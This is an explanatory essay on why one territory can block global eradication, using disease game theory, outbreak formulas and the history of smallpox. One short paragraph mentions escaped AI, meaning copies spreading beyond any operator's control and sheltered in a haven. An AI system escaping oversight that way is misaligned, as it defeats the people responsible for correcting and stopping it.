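# Safe havens and the limits of global eradication

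## Why one territory can stop a global eradication

Eradication is the permanent reduction of something to zero worldwide, so that defences against it can stop. Most attempts have targeted infectious diseases. Campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria failed, the one against smallpox succeeded, and those against polio and guinea worm are still running. Vets have eradicated one animal disease, rinderpest, which affects cattle. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization announced its eradication on 28 June 2011, ten years after the last recorded case, according to *The niche reduction approach*.

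Anything that spreads can return to a cleared country from one that still has it, so a campaign has to finish everywhere at about the same time. A haven is a territory where the target survives because the campaign cannot operate there effectively. As long as one haven remains, every other country has to keep guarding against the target's return.

### What changes when the target is zero worldwide

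The usual definitions come from the Dahlem Workshop, a meeting of specialists in March 1997 that Dowdle summarised in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. Each definition is stricter than the one before.

Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level and continuing the work that keeps it there. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease. A country that provides clean water and treats sick children will have fewer deaths largely regardless of what its neighbours do, but it has to keep doing both indefinitely.

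Elimination means reducing a disease to zero in one country or region, where defences must continue because the disease can return. Mongolia and Cambodia both eliminated measles, then lost their elimination status after imported infections set off large outbreaks. *Challenges for Sustaining Measles Elimination* attributes these losses to countries pursuing elimination without coordination, and describes some of their successes as "Pyrrhic victories".

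Eradication is the only one of the three that lets countries stop their measures against a disease. The United States had already rid itself of smallpox when the global campaign began, but it was still vaccinating because the disease could arrive from abroad. Eradication spared it that expense, about $150 million a year. (Dowdle places extinction above eradication, meaning that the agent no longer exists even in a laboratory, but he has no example of it.) Some people speak of "regional eradication", but participants at Dahlem suggested that the phrase was contradictory, according to a later expert group's report published by the US health agency CDC. Their objection was reasonable, because a region that has cleared a disease still has to pay for defences against its return.

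Countries can safely stop vaccinating against a disease only once it is gone everywhere. In *Eradication versus control*, the economist Scott Barrett (2004) considered a disease that governments already control so tightly that slightly more vaccination would eradicate it. He argued that staying at that level makes no sense, because for a little extra money they could stop vaccinating for good. Where eradication is feasible, then, the best policy is either fairly modest control or eradication, never intensive control without end. A haven leaves every other country paying for intensive control with no end date. Funders do not accept this indefinitely. In *The challenging concept of eradication*, Caplan and Mamo (2024) warn that long, complicated eradication campaigns threaten the commitment of donors, health workers and governments.

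This matters only if eradication is technically possible. Dowdle lists three main conditions: a measure that interrupts transmission, a practical test that finds infections, and an agent that cannot live without humans. The yellow fever campaign failed on the third condition, a biological obstacle, when researchers found that monkeys in the border regions of Brazil carried the virus. The obstacle in a haven is political or social, because the tools would work well enough there if somebody could use them.

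### The weakest link

Global eradication is a public good in the economic sense, because no country can be excluded from the benefit and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. A common problem with such goods is free-riding, where each country waits for others to pay. But public goods differ in how separate efforts combine, and *From weakest-link to best-shot*, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), sets out three rules for how they do.

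The standard assumption was that if the members of a community contribute amounts x₁, x₂ and so on, everyone gets the sum, X = x₁ + x₂ + … Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way. It makes no difference where a tonne is cut, so the world can manage without cuts by the smallest emitters. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* mentions Monaco and Montenegro as examples.

Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest single contribution, so one actor can supply the good alone. Barrett gives the example of polio vaccine in his chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006). The March of Dimes, a private American charity, paid for the research behind both types of vaccine, and the whole world now has that knowledge.

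In a weakest-link good, X is the smallest contribution: the participant who contributes least sets the level that everybody gets. Hirshleifer's picture is a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Eradication is about as clear a case as exists, and the algebra behind it is short. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, starts from R₀, the average number of new cases that one case causes when nobody is immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune and people mix evenly, one case causes

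R = (1 − p)R₀

new cases. The disease dies out locally once R falls below one, so the critical level of immunity is

p_c = 1 − 1/R₀.

Barrett puts R₀ for polio at about 6, which makes p_c five sixths, or 83%. Measles can have an R₀ more than twice as high, which raises p_c to about 92% or more. Eradication requires every country to reach the critical level, including the country with the lowest level: min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ p_c.

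Suppose there are ten countries of equal size. Nine immunise 95% of their people against polio and the tenth immunises 60%. Average coverage is 91.5%, above the 83% threshold. But in the tenth country each case still causes 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 others, so the disease keeps spreading there. In the other nine, an imported case causes only 0.3 new cases on average, so outbreaks die out, but only while those countries keep vaccinating at 95%. Vaccinating more people in the nine would not stop the disease in the tenth. This result depends on people mixing mainly within their own country. If everyone on earth mixed evenly, each country's coverage would in effect be the world average, and Barrett notes that elimination and eradication would then be the same thing.

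Hirshleifer's analysis gives fairly good reason to hope that the tenth country would want to catch up. When the smallest contribution sets the total, anyone who holds back loses along with everyone else, so there is less to gain by leaving the work to others. He showed that communities fall short of the right amount by less under this weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, and by more under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

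Barrett's model is less comforting because the last infected country counts only its own gain from finishing, although the whole world would benefit, and because its people become safer even if it does nothing, as other countries clear the disease and fewer infections arrive from abroad. If finishing is still worthwhile for the last country once all the others have finished, eradication is what game theorists call a coordination game, and each government needs only an assurance that the rest will do their part. If finishing is not worthwhile for that country, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett concluded that an outside party would have to enforce it. The World Health Organization cannot do this, because its constitution allows it to adopt regulations but not to punish a state that ignores them. An ordinary treaty is not much help either, since states choose whether to join,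 and a treaty that nearly every country joins may be no better for achieving eradication than one that only half of them join.

### Four kinds of haven

In the model, each country is a single decision-maker in full control of its territory, so it fails to eliminate a disease only if it lacks the incentive. Real countries can fail for other reasons, too. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) found that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate smallpox and that success depended on help from others.

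An unwilling host is a government that could act against the target on its territory but chooses not to. The clearest example is the last country in a prisoner's dilemma. A less clear-cut example is China at the start of the SARS outbreak, when the authorities kept the new disease secret and it spread around the world within weeks. They had no legal duty to report it, because the international rules of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

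An incapable host is a government that would act but lacks the means or the control of its territory. India tried to eliminate smallpox on its own and failed, even though it stood to gain far more than the effort would cost. According to Barrett, it lacked the technical and managerial expertise.

A barred territory is a haven that the campaign cannot enter because of fighting or an armed group. Dowdle counts war and civil disturbance among the main weaknesses of eradication programmes. The preface to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume suggests that smallpox eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, a conflict in which WHO had no authority to intervene.

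The last kind is a refusing population, people the campaign can reach but who reject the measure or whose local leaders reject it for them. Barrett shows that people may refuse even without rumour or hostility. The smallpox vaccine killed a few people in every million and made many others seriously ill. As more of a person's neighbours become immune, the risk of catching the disease falls, but the risk from the vaccine stays the same. In his model, people who decide purely for themselves always stop short of the critical level if vaccination has any drawback for them. A campaign should therefore expect some refusal near the end even among people who trust it, and distrust will add to that refusal.

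Four questions separate the kinds.

| Question | Kind of haven if the answer is no | What a remedy has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Would the authorities act? | Unwilling host | The government's reasons, by payment, pressure or assurance that others will act |
| Can they act? | Incapable host | Its means: money, staff, equipment, training |
| May outsiders enter? | Barred territory | Access, by agreement with whoever holds the ground |
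| Do people accept the measure? | Refusing population | Consent, through people whom the community trusts |

The second and third questions are easy to confuse. Suppose a government has lost a province to rebels and cannot act there. If foreign teams can still work in the province, the province is an incapable host, and outside money and staff may be enough. If the rebels turn the teams back, it is a barred territory, and giving the government more money will not get them in.

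The right remedy therefore depends on why a territory is failing. Barrett reports that WHO's polio staff began publicly naming countries and provinces that were slacking. This might move an official who could do better, but it cannot give a health ministry nurses or vehicles it lacks, and trade sanctions against that ministry's government would probably leave it with fewer. A bigger shipment of vaccine does not help in a town where parents refuse it.

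A haven can be smaller than a country. Eradication succeeds or fails, as Barrett put it, in the place with the least favourable conditions, and his candidate for polio in 2004 was Kano, one state within Nigeria. When the target is software, the haven can be as small as a single company or data centre. A company that rents out servers and ignores police requests can shelter a criminal operation even in a country whose government would gladly shut it down. The same questions then apply to the owner as to a country's authorities.

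Researchers have asked whether one territory could also stop the eradication of escaped AI, meaning copies of an AI system that neither its developer nor any authorised operator controls. If such copies could spread to new machines, a clean-up that missed one data centre, or one country that protected them, might have to start again.

A territory can also have more than one kind of obstacle. An armed group may keep vaccinators out while its preachers tell parents that the vaccine is harmful, so that after a ceasefire the teams can reach homes but parents still refuse. A government may both lack staff and not want them, so aid alone will fall short. The only way to find every obstacle is to keep asking the remaining questions after the first "no".

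A country's ability to help eradicate a disease can also change over time. When the last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, the country had a government that could help isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. That government fell in 1991. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary written just after the Bali climate conference of December 2007, speculates that a smallpox campaign at that time would probably have failed, and points to the polio still circulating along the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

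## Judging how much a haven leaks and whether to pay for its cooperation

While a haven remains, countries that have cleared the disease pay to keep up their defences and to deal with the cases that arrive anyway. A campaign needs at least a rough estimate of both costs before it can decide how much the haven's cooperation is worth.

### What follows an exportation

An exportation occurs when the target travels from a haven to a place that had been cleared of it. Its consequences depend mostly on R in that place.

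If R is below 1, the chain of infection dies out. The first case causes R others on average, those cause R² between them, and so on, so the expected total, including the first case, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

If there are n exportations a year, the cleared countries should expect n/(1 − R) cases a year. With n = 20, that is 40 cases at R = 0.5 and 200 at R = 0.9. For polio, with an R₀ of 6, R is 0.5 when about 92% of people are immune and 0.9 when 85% are. A country where immunity falls by those seven points can therefore have five times as many cases, even if the number of exportations stays the same.

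A measles outbreak that began at the Disney theme parks in California in December 2014 gives an idea of the sizes involved. In *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak*, Blumberg, Worden and colleagues (2015) started from 40 Californians infected at the parks and a state total of 131 cases by April, which together imply an R of 0.69. This illustrates the formula but does not test it, because R comes from the same counts. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 1.04, so even 131 cases were not quite enough to rule out an R above 1.

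If R is above 1, a chain can still die out by luck, but it can also grow until somebody mounts a new campaign against it. The simplest branching model assumes that each case infects others at a constant rate and is equally likely to stop being infectious at any moment. Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one case dies out. The next event is a new infection with probability R/(1 + R), and otherwise the case ends. After a new infection there are two cases, and both of their chains have to die out, which has probability q². So

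q = 1/(1 + R) + [R/(1 + R)]q²,

and the solution below 1 is q = 1/R. All n chains die out with probability (1/R)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one takes hold is

1 − (1/R)ⁿ.

At R = 1.5, a single exportation takes hold a third of the time, but with ten exportations the chance is about 98%.

Thompson (2020), in *Novel Coronavirus Outbreak in Wuhan, China, 2020*, used this model in the first weeks of COVID-19 and estimated a 0.41 chance that one imported case would start sustained transmission. If intense surveillance halved the time between a patient's first symptoms and admission to hospital, the chance would fall to 0.012, because R dropped below 1 in most of the versions he fitted. With the same surveillance, the chance from ten imported cases was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.65. He assumed that people become infectious only when symptoms appear, but noted that early reports already disputed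 this.

The two formulas suggest different priorities. When R is below 1, halving the number of exportations halves the number of cases. When R is above 1, halving them helps much less. At R = 1.5, cutting exportations from ten to five only lowers the chance of an outbreak from 98% to 87%, and more will arrive next year. Bringing R below 1 where the exportations land is far more effective, and this is the purpose of a buffer zone around a haven. Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, using a more detailed model of an exporting and an importing place. In their model, screening travellers at departure could not prevent outbreaks where R was above 1, because people in the early stage of infection passed undetected. Border measures introduced only after the first local case almost always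 came too late, while surveillance in the exporting place gave more warning. But a haven that keeps the eradication campaign out usually keeps its surveillance out too.

### Where the formulas fail

Both formulas treat exportations as independent of one another and R as constant. The outbreak formula also assumes that the dispersion parameter, k, which measures variation in how many people each case infects, is 1. It is smaller when a few people cause most of the infections, and for some diseases it is much less than 1. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k for that disease at around 0.1, meaning that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of transmission.

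At R = 1.5 and k = 0.1, a single exportation takes hold only about 7% of the time, because most exported cases infect nobody. Ten exportations start an outbreak about half the time, compared with 98% under the simple formula, and it would take nearly 60 to reach 98%. *Superspreaders and High Variance Infectious Diseases* (Oz, Rubinstein and Safra, 2020) makes the general point that an outbreak may fail to occur in such conditions even though R is above 1. The simple formula can also underestimate the risk. If cases differ less than the simplest model assumes, the chance that one exportation takes hold at R = 1.5 can rise from 33% to about 58%.

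R also varies from place to place. The Disneyland outbreak reached Quebec, where 158 people fell ill in a religious community that did not vaccinate. A national average would not have shown this risk, so a campaign should estimate R for the communities that exported cases are likely to reach. R can also change during an outbreak, as people notice it and respond. Blumberg and colleagues estimated R at 1.20 for the first round of spread outside the parks and 0.47 afterwards, although the difference could have been due to chance.

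The expected number of cases is also a poor guide to the worst year. Blumberg and colleagues used 60 measles introductions a year into the United States and an earlier estimate of R = 0.52, which together imply about 125 cases a year. Their model predicted a cluster as large as the one from Disneyland, with 147 cases nationwide, once every 14,200 years. With less favourable but still plausible values of R and k, it predicted one every 140 years. Since a cluster of that size had just happened, a planner would be wise to put little trust in the 14,200-year estimate.

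### Measuring the leak

Case counts alone can't measure how much a haven leaks, because they also depend on how far each exportation spreads. Two hundred cases a year could come from 20 exportations at R = 0.9 or from 100 at R = 0.5. The cleared countries should raise their own immunity if R is 0.9, whereas the haven deserves more of the attention if R is 0.5.

The sizes of the separate chains can distinguish the two. The average chain has 1/(1 − R) cases, so R is one minus the reciprocal of the average size. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) tested this approach on monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where people caught the virus from animals and passed it on for a short while. Chain sizes gave an R of 0.30, the same as detailed contact tracing did. A related method uses the share of cases that are imported,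 which is 1 − R if every chain starts with one imported case. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* used both methods, and a third based on how many rounds of infection each outbreak lasted. If health workers notice big outbreaks but miss single cases, all three methods overestimate R and make the haven appear to leak less than it does.

To use any of these methods, investigators must know which cases came from the haven. Travel histories help, but genetic sequencing is often better. Viruses pick up small genetic changes as they spread, so laboratories can compare a sample with viruses from the haven and estimate how long ago the two lines separated. A virus with no recent relatives on record has probably been circulating undetected.

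Sudan found polio in May 2004, more than three years after its last reported case, and officials first assumed that the virus had come from Nigeria. Some of it had, but laboratory studies showed that one type of poliovirus had been circulating undetected in Sudan for more than three years and another for nearly five, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson in *Control and Eradication*. Sudan was therefore a haven itself, even though its surveillance had met the usual standards throughout that time.

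Sewage sampling can detect infections that no doctor sees. Most people who catch polio are never paralysed, but they shed the virus in their stool, so a laboratory can find it in a town's waste water before anybody falls ill. A negative result only covers people whose waste reaches the sampling point, and remote villages often have no sewers.

To measure the spread of malicious software, investigators can take over an internet address that infected machines contact for instructions, then record which machines connect and from where. The counts are rough because many machines can share one IP address and one machine can use several in a week. They also omit software that never contacts the address the investigators control.

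### The odds of universal consent

A leak matters less if every state is likely to join the campaign soon. Suppose there are 195 states and each complies independently with probability 0.99. The chance that all comply is 0.99¹⁹⁵, or 14%. If each complies with probability 0.999, the chance is 82%. For a 95% chance, each state would have to comply with probability of about 0.9997. Campaigns also take years. If each state complies with probability 0.999 in any one year, the chance that all comply throughout a ten-year campaign is 14%.

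States do not decide independently, though, and this can change the result substantially. Suppose relations between the major powers are good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1, and each state complies with probability 0.999 when relations are good and 0.909 when they are bad. The average for any one state is still 0.99, but the chance that all comply rises from 14% to 74%. Failures also cluster, however, so the campaign should expect about 18 holdouts when relations are bad.

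States' decisions can also be negatively correlated because, as Barrett showed, one country's progress leaves its neighbours with less reason to act. So the 14% is neither a forecast nor a lower limit. It mainly shows that a plan requiring every state's consent needs a way to make their decisions depend on one another or to recover from a refusal.

### When joining pays

Barrett's eradication game describes how these decisions depend on one another. For a given state, let c be the cost of eliminating the disease at home, e its gain from doing so while the disease survives elsewhere, and g its gain from doing so once every other state has finished. Normally g is larger than e, because finishing last lets the state stop vaccinating. All three are present values, which means future years are discounted. A state's best reply is the choice that serves it best given what the others do, and a Nash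 equilibrium is a situation in which every state plays its best reply. When states are alike, there are four possibilities.

| Gains and costs | What states do | What eradication needs |
|---|---|---|
| The world's total gain is below the total cost | Control the disease | Nothing, since it is not worth doing |
| e is above c | Eliminate it whatever the others do | No agreement |
| c lies between e and g | Eliminate it only if the others will | Assurance that the others will finish |
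| g is below c, but the world's total gain is above the total cost | Refuse to be the last to finish | A payment or a penalty |

Real states differ, so most may be in the second or third row while one is in the fourth. Let G be the gain to everybody else if that state finishes, and T a transfer, meaning a payment from the others to it. A deal leaves both sides better off if

c − g < T < G.

The leak calculation gives a value for G. Let D be the yearly cost of the defences that other countries could stop after eradication, h the cost of each case, and r the discount rate. Then

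G = [D + nh/(1 − R)]/r.

Suppose the defences cost $10 million a year, and the haven sends 20 exportations a year to places where R = 0.9. That makes 200 cases a year, which cost $2 million at $10,000 each. With r = 3%, G is $12 million divided by 0.03, or $400 million. Five sixths of this comes from the defences. A haven that hardly leaks can therefore cost nearly as much as one that leaks a lot, as long as nobody feels safe enough to stop vaccinating.

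Countries have to stop using the live polio vaccine after eradication for the gain to be real. *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* (2013) treats the decision to stop as a separate game. A country that kept using the vaccine would expose the countries that had stopped to viruses descended from it.

### What a holdout can charge

Suppose finishing would cost the haven's government $50 million and gain it only $30 million. It will refuse, although the world would gain $430 million. Any payment above $20 million would make finishing worthwhile for the haven, and any payment below $400 million would be worthwhile for the other states. A penalty that made refusal at least $20 million more expensive would also work, and *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* lists both incentives and disincentives as remedies for a "recalcitrant country". The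 other states should offer less if one of them might still fail. If there is an even chance that they all finish, a payment made in advance is worth at most $200 million to them, so it is better to pay once the results are known.

The price rises if the government profits while the disease persists. Suppose donors give it $6 million a year to contain the disease, and this aid will end after eradication. At a 3% discount rate, the aid is worth $200 million, so the government now needs at least $220 million to finish. The donors can still afford a deal, because ending the aid would save them the same $200 million, on top of the $400 million they already stood to gain. They could also promise to continue the aid for other purposes after eradication, which would bring the minimum back to $20 million. But if a rival power outside the bargain pays the government $12 million a year to keep the campaign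 out, the government would need at least $420 million. Finishing is worth only $400 million to the donors, so no deal is possible.

A government can also bluff about how much it gains from eradication. If its gain is $70 million, finishing is already in its interest, but it may claim a gain of $30 million and demand payment. Donors who cannot check the claim have a hard choice, because waiting costs them $12 million a year. Paying one reluctant government also gives others a reason to appear reluctant.

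With several holdouts, a bargain that would benefit everyone can fail. Suppose there are three, each of which would spend $50 million on eradication and gain $30 million from it, and everyone else would gain $400 million if all three finish. Covering the three shortfalls takes $60 million, which leaves a surplus of $340 million. But each holdout can say that eradication is impossible without it and demand the whole surplus on top of its $20 million, for a total of $1.08 billion. Even if each asked for only half the surplus on top of its $20 million, the demands would total $570 million, which is more than the $400 million gain, so there would be no deal.

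Settling with the holdouts one at a time does not solve this. Suppose the first two accept $20 million each. The last can then demand almost $400 million, because the earlier payments are already spent. Barrett points out that past spending on polio is likewise irrelevant to a decision made today. Paying the last holdout would still be worthwhile, but the donors would have spent about $440 million in total to gain $400 million. Donors who foresee this may never make the first payment.

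It is better to make one offer to all three, covering the costs each can document and valid only if all of them accept. This works only if the donors are prepared to withdraw the offer when one refuses, but they will still have $400 million at stake and will be tempted to reopen negotiations.

### What smallpox cost and saved

Smallpox was an easier case than any of these examples. Barrett put the benefit of eradicating it at about $1.35 billion a year, against roughly $100 million of international spending over about ten years. At a 3% discount rate, the ratio of benefits to costs is about 450 to 1. Miller and colleagues give 483 to 1 on slightly different figures, or 159 to 1 including the $200 million that the infected countries spent themselves. An earlier paper by Barrett put the ratio at about 90 to 1.

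These figures are crude, because the benefits for all developing countries are extrapolated from India and those for all industrial countries from the United States. Miller and colleagues also say that eradication should be compared with the best alternative, and many countries were already getting rid of smallpox on their own. But even if the ratios were too high by a factor of ten, eradication would still have been an excellent investment.

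The distribution of the gains matters more for the game. India's campaign cost it about $17 million a year, and estimates of its annual benefit include $150 million and $722 million. India needed help with the organisation it lacked, but it did not need a bribe. The United States saved $150 million a year, including $14.5 million from no longer checking international traffic and delaying ships to do so. Barrett calculated that the United States would have gained 50 times its outlay even if it had paid the whole international bill.

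The United States did not pay the whole bill, and for a long time no one else did either. In the first seven years, all the donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett thinks the United States held back partly because it hoped others would contribute and thought they should. The gains were also spread thinly within each country, so no group had much reason to lobby for the money. The campaign got the money it needed only after other countries, especially Sweden, helped pay.

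## Getting rival powers to agree and finishing inside a war: smallpox

Free-riding only partly explains why the smallpox campaign was underfunded for so long. Until the mid-1960s, it was a Soviet project within an organisation whose largest donor, the United States, had already committed to eradicating malaria.

The variola virus caused smallpox and passed directly from one person to another. The common form killed about a third of its victims and left the survivors scarred but immune for life. A milder form, variola minor, killed far fewer. As late as 1967, smallpox was killing an estimated two million people a year, according to the historian Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010).

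### A Soviet proposal and an American change of mind

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote on its policy and budget, rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic in 1955. The Soviet Union, which had stayed away from WHO for most of the previous decade, revived the proposal in 1958 at the Assembly's meeting in Minneapolis. Its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, quoted Thomas Jefferson's letter to Edward Jenner, the English doctor who introduced vaccination, and predicted that the world could be rid of smallpox within ten years.

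Zhdanov had a practical reason for the proposal. His country had stopped its own transmission in 1936 but still recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957, because travellers kept bringing the virus in from Afghanistan and Iran. This figure comes from Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988), in *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the campaign's official history. (Donald Henderson, an American, ran the campaign for most of its life, and his co-authors included other senior staff. They were judging their own work, although they are frank about WHO's failings.)

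The Soviet Union also had political reasons. Nikita Khrushchev was pursuing "peaceful coexistence" with the West, and the malaria campaign, which the United States largely funded, had no role for Soviet experts. A smallpox campaign gave the Soviet Union an initiative of its own. The Soviets offered WHO 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which stays potent in hot countries without refrigeration.

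The Assembly adopted the goal unanimously in 1959, but the vote committed members to little. WHO estimated that vaccinating everyone in the infected countries would cost $97.7 million, but its smallpox budget for 1960 was about $191,000. No delegate remarked on the difference, and the American delegation did not speak in the debate. According to Manela, the US government's attitude was that if the Soviets wanted to show enthusiasm for international health, they could join the malaria campaign.

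By the early 1960s that campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT. American epidemiologists began to recommend smallpox as a better target. President Lyndon Johnson needed a way to show goodwill towards poorer countries while the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation. The United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year, and in May of that year Johnson announced that the United States would help to eradicate smallpox within a decade.

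The practical commitment arose more accidentally, from a measles campaign. American scientists had tested a measles vaccine in Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) in 1961, and it was so popular that by 1965 the US aid agency had promised help to 11 countries in the region. The agency asked CDC to supply the technical staff. Henderson, then at CDC, thought the measles plan made little sense, because these countries could not afford to continue it when the aid ended. He and his colleagues proposed adding smallpox vaccination, which might have lasting results, and expanding the programme to 18 countries. The White House agreed. Fenner and colleagues call the American commitment "a reluctantly accepted by-product of a regional measles vaccination campaign".

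### The vote of 1966

WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, a malaria specialist, doubted that anyone could eradicate smallpox and feared that a second failure would ruin WHO's credibility. In his budget for 1967 he asked for $2.4 million for smallpox as a separate item, so governments that had voted for eradication would have to decide whether to pay for it.

Neither superpower supported the full amount. The Soviet Union backed a French proposal for a lower budget with about $1 million for smallpox, and the United States proposed $1.4 million. A budget needed two thirds of the votes cast to pass.

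| Proposal | Smallpox share | Votes needed | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | About $1 million | 56 | 18 | 66 |
| United States | $1.4 million | 60 | 36 | 54 |
| Director-general | $2.4 million | 58 | 60 | 26 |

The director-general's budget passed by two votes, the narrowest margin in WHO's history. Nineteen developing countries had spoken for it, along with Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The American delegation considered the budget too large, but the west and central African delegates were especially keen on it because the United States had promised their countries help with smallpox and measles.

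The sums were small. The full amount would add $801,660 to the American contribution for the year, while US officials estimated that their own routine smallpox vaccination cost $20 million, a figure that was much too low. Britain's extra share was $165,210, and it had recently spent $3.8 million on outbreaks that began with imported cases. Most rich countries still objected on principle to any rapid growth in a UN agency's budget.

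### What each power had to concede

The intensified programme began in January 1967 with Henderson in charge. The Soviet government complained at first that the post should have gone to a Russian, since the campaign was a Soviet idea. But it kept donating vaccine, and gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses that countries used. The United States paid $25 million directly towards a total international cost of $98 million, and more through its WHO contributions.

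These gifts were easy for both countries to make. The Soviet Union was already producing 100 million doses of heat-stable vaccine a year by 1959 and said it could triple its output. The United States had plenty of money and trained epidemiologists. Neither had to change its foreign policy or abandon an ally. The agreement required no inspections on their territory, apart from some quality control of Soviet vaccine. Henderson handled complaints about that privately to avoid embarrassing Moscow.

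WHO also solved the problem of who would get the credit, since both powers could support a WHO campaign even though neither would have wanted to join its rival's. Manela thinks it helped, too, that political leaders lost interest after the first announcements, because officials who shared a professional outlook could then work together without much supervision. Henderson briefed both delegations before each Assembly, and American and Soviet diplomats pressed reluctant health officials in infected countries.

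Henderson recalled only one failure in this collaboration, when a Soviet co-author insisted that the final report omit a quotation from the dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela found in the archives that the relationship was more fragile than Henderson recalled.

### China outside the agreement

China had no part in this. The People's Republic did not join WHO until the early 1970s, and the cost estimates of 1959, 1965 and 1966 for "global" eradication left it out. Yet it had already stopped smallpox by about 1961, using its own vaccine in compulsory mass campaigns that started in 1950.

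China had enough reason to eliminate smallpox whatever other countries did. Its government had signed no agreement, but this made no difference to eradication. The precedent is encouraging for a campaign that cannot get every state to join, although it applies only where a government outside the campaign has the motive and administrative reach to do the work alone.

But other countries could not rely on China's success until it was confirmed. Visitors' reports suggested that the disease was under control, but WHO got the data to confirm this only in 1978, when a team visited. If China had stayed closed, other countries would have had to either trust those reports or keep vaccinating. A government outside an agreement can eliminate a disease in its own territory, but it must eventually let outsiders verify the result.

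### Finding cases instead of vaccinating everyone

The early campaign had aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of people in every infected country. By the formula p_c = 1 − 1/R₀, this would be enough for a disease with an R₀ of 5. That target is hard to reach in a country with few roads. Ethiopia had 25.5 million people, so 80% meant 20.4 million vaccinations. In neighbouring Democratic Yemen, which was also mountainous, a vaccinator averaged about 50 smallpox vaccinations a day. At that rate, 100 vaccinators working every day would have taken 11 years to vaccinate 80% of Ethiopians, and millions of children would have been born in the meantime.

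The alternative was surveillance and containment, which Henderson brought from CDC. The 1966 plan added it to mass vaccination, and over the next few years it became the main method.

1. Every clinic and hospital sends in a weekly report, even if it has seen no smallpox, and staff contact any that fail to report. Searchers also ask about cases in schools, markets and villages.
2. When a suspected case turns up, a team confirms the diagnosis and isolates the patient until the last scabs have fallen off.
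3. The team asks where the patient caught the disease, which often leads to an outbreak that nobody has reported. It also lists everyone the patient has met since the fever began.
4. It vaccinates those contacts, then the people living around them. Vaccination within a few days of exposure usually prevents smallpox or makes it milder.
5. The team watches the contacts until the incubation period of 7 to 17 days has passed. If one of them falls ill, it repeats the process around the new case.

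Let d be the share of cases that teams find in time, and e the share of infections from each of those cases that they prevent. Then

R = (1 − p)R₀(1 − de).

Suppose that in some district each case would infect two others if left alone. Mass vaccination would have to reach more than half of the susceptible people to end the outbreak. But if teams find 80% of cases and prevent three quarters of the infections each of those would cause, R, the average number of people each case infects, falls to 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The outbreak then dies out even though vaccinators never reached most of the district.

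Containment needed far less access than mass vaccination. Teams had to enter only the places with smallpox, and for weeks rather than years. In Sudan, a medical officer started a containment programme in January 1972, and it worked so quickly that the WHO consultants meant to strengthen it arrived as the last cases were occurring. The break in Sudan's civil war came in the same year, so the method probably wasn't the only reason for the success.

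The method is more demanding in other ways. It needs information from everywhere, including places where the campaign does no vaccinating. The formula also assumes that the missed cases are scattered. If they are all in one valley that searchers can't enter, d is zero there and R is still 2. A containment team also needs the consent of the particular people around a case, whereas a mass campaign can skip some people if it vaccinates enough of their neighbours.

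In India, some teams vaccinated people without their consent. One training manual told staff to be persistent and to report refusals to higher authorities. Manela describes a night raid in Bihar in which vaccinators broke into a tribal leader's house and vaccinated him after a violent struggle. Manela considers physical force unusual, but the campaign did not succeed through voluntary vaccination alone.

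### Ethiopia: a government that said no

Ethiopia was the last infected country to join the programme. For nearly three years, its imperial government turned down WHO's requests to visit. According to Land Portal's summary of a book on the Ethiopian campaign, the government also disputed that the country had any smallpox.

The main reason for the refusal was bureaucratic, according to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, another chapter of the official history. A malaria programme with 8,000 staff and a budget of more than $8 million a year, most of it foreign aid, was making little progress. Its American adviser and his Ethiopian counterpart persuaded the health minister that a second eradication programme would ruin it and that he should not receive WHO's smallpox staff at all. Part of the American aid programme was therefore obstructing a campaign that the American president had endorsed.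 Approaches through Geneva and Washington achieved nothing.

Then, in October 1969, a letter arrived accepting a visit. A subordinate had sent it while the minister was abroad. Henderson and a WHO colleague, Ehsan Shafa, flew to Addis Ababa immediately, and the minister was displeased to find them there when he returned. He said his position had not changed but let them spend two weeks writing a plan. The programme started in 1971.

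For the first four years, a team of fewer than 100 Ethiopian health workers, WHO staff and foreign volunteers ran Ethiopia's smallpox campaign, mostly on foot or by mule. More than half the population lived over a day's walk from any road. People spoke 70 languages and dialects, so a team sometimes needed two or three interpreters in succession to ask a villager about smallpox. With so few workers, Ethiopia had little choice but to use surveillance and containment, and Land Portal describes it as the first country to do so from the first day.

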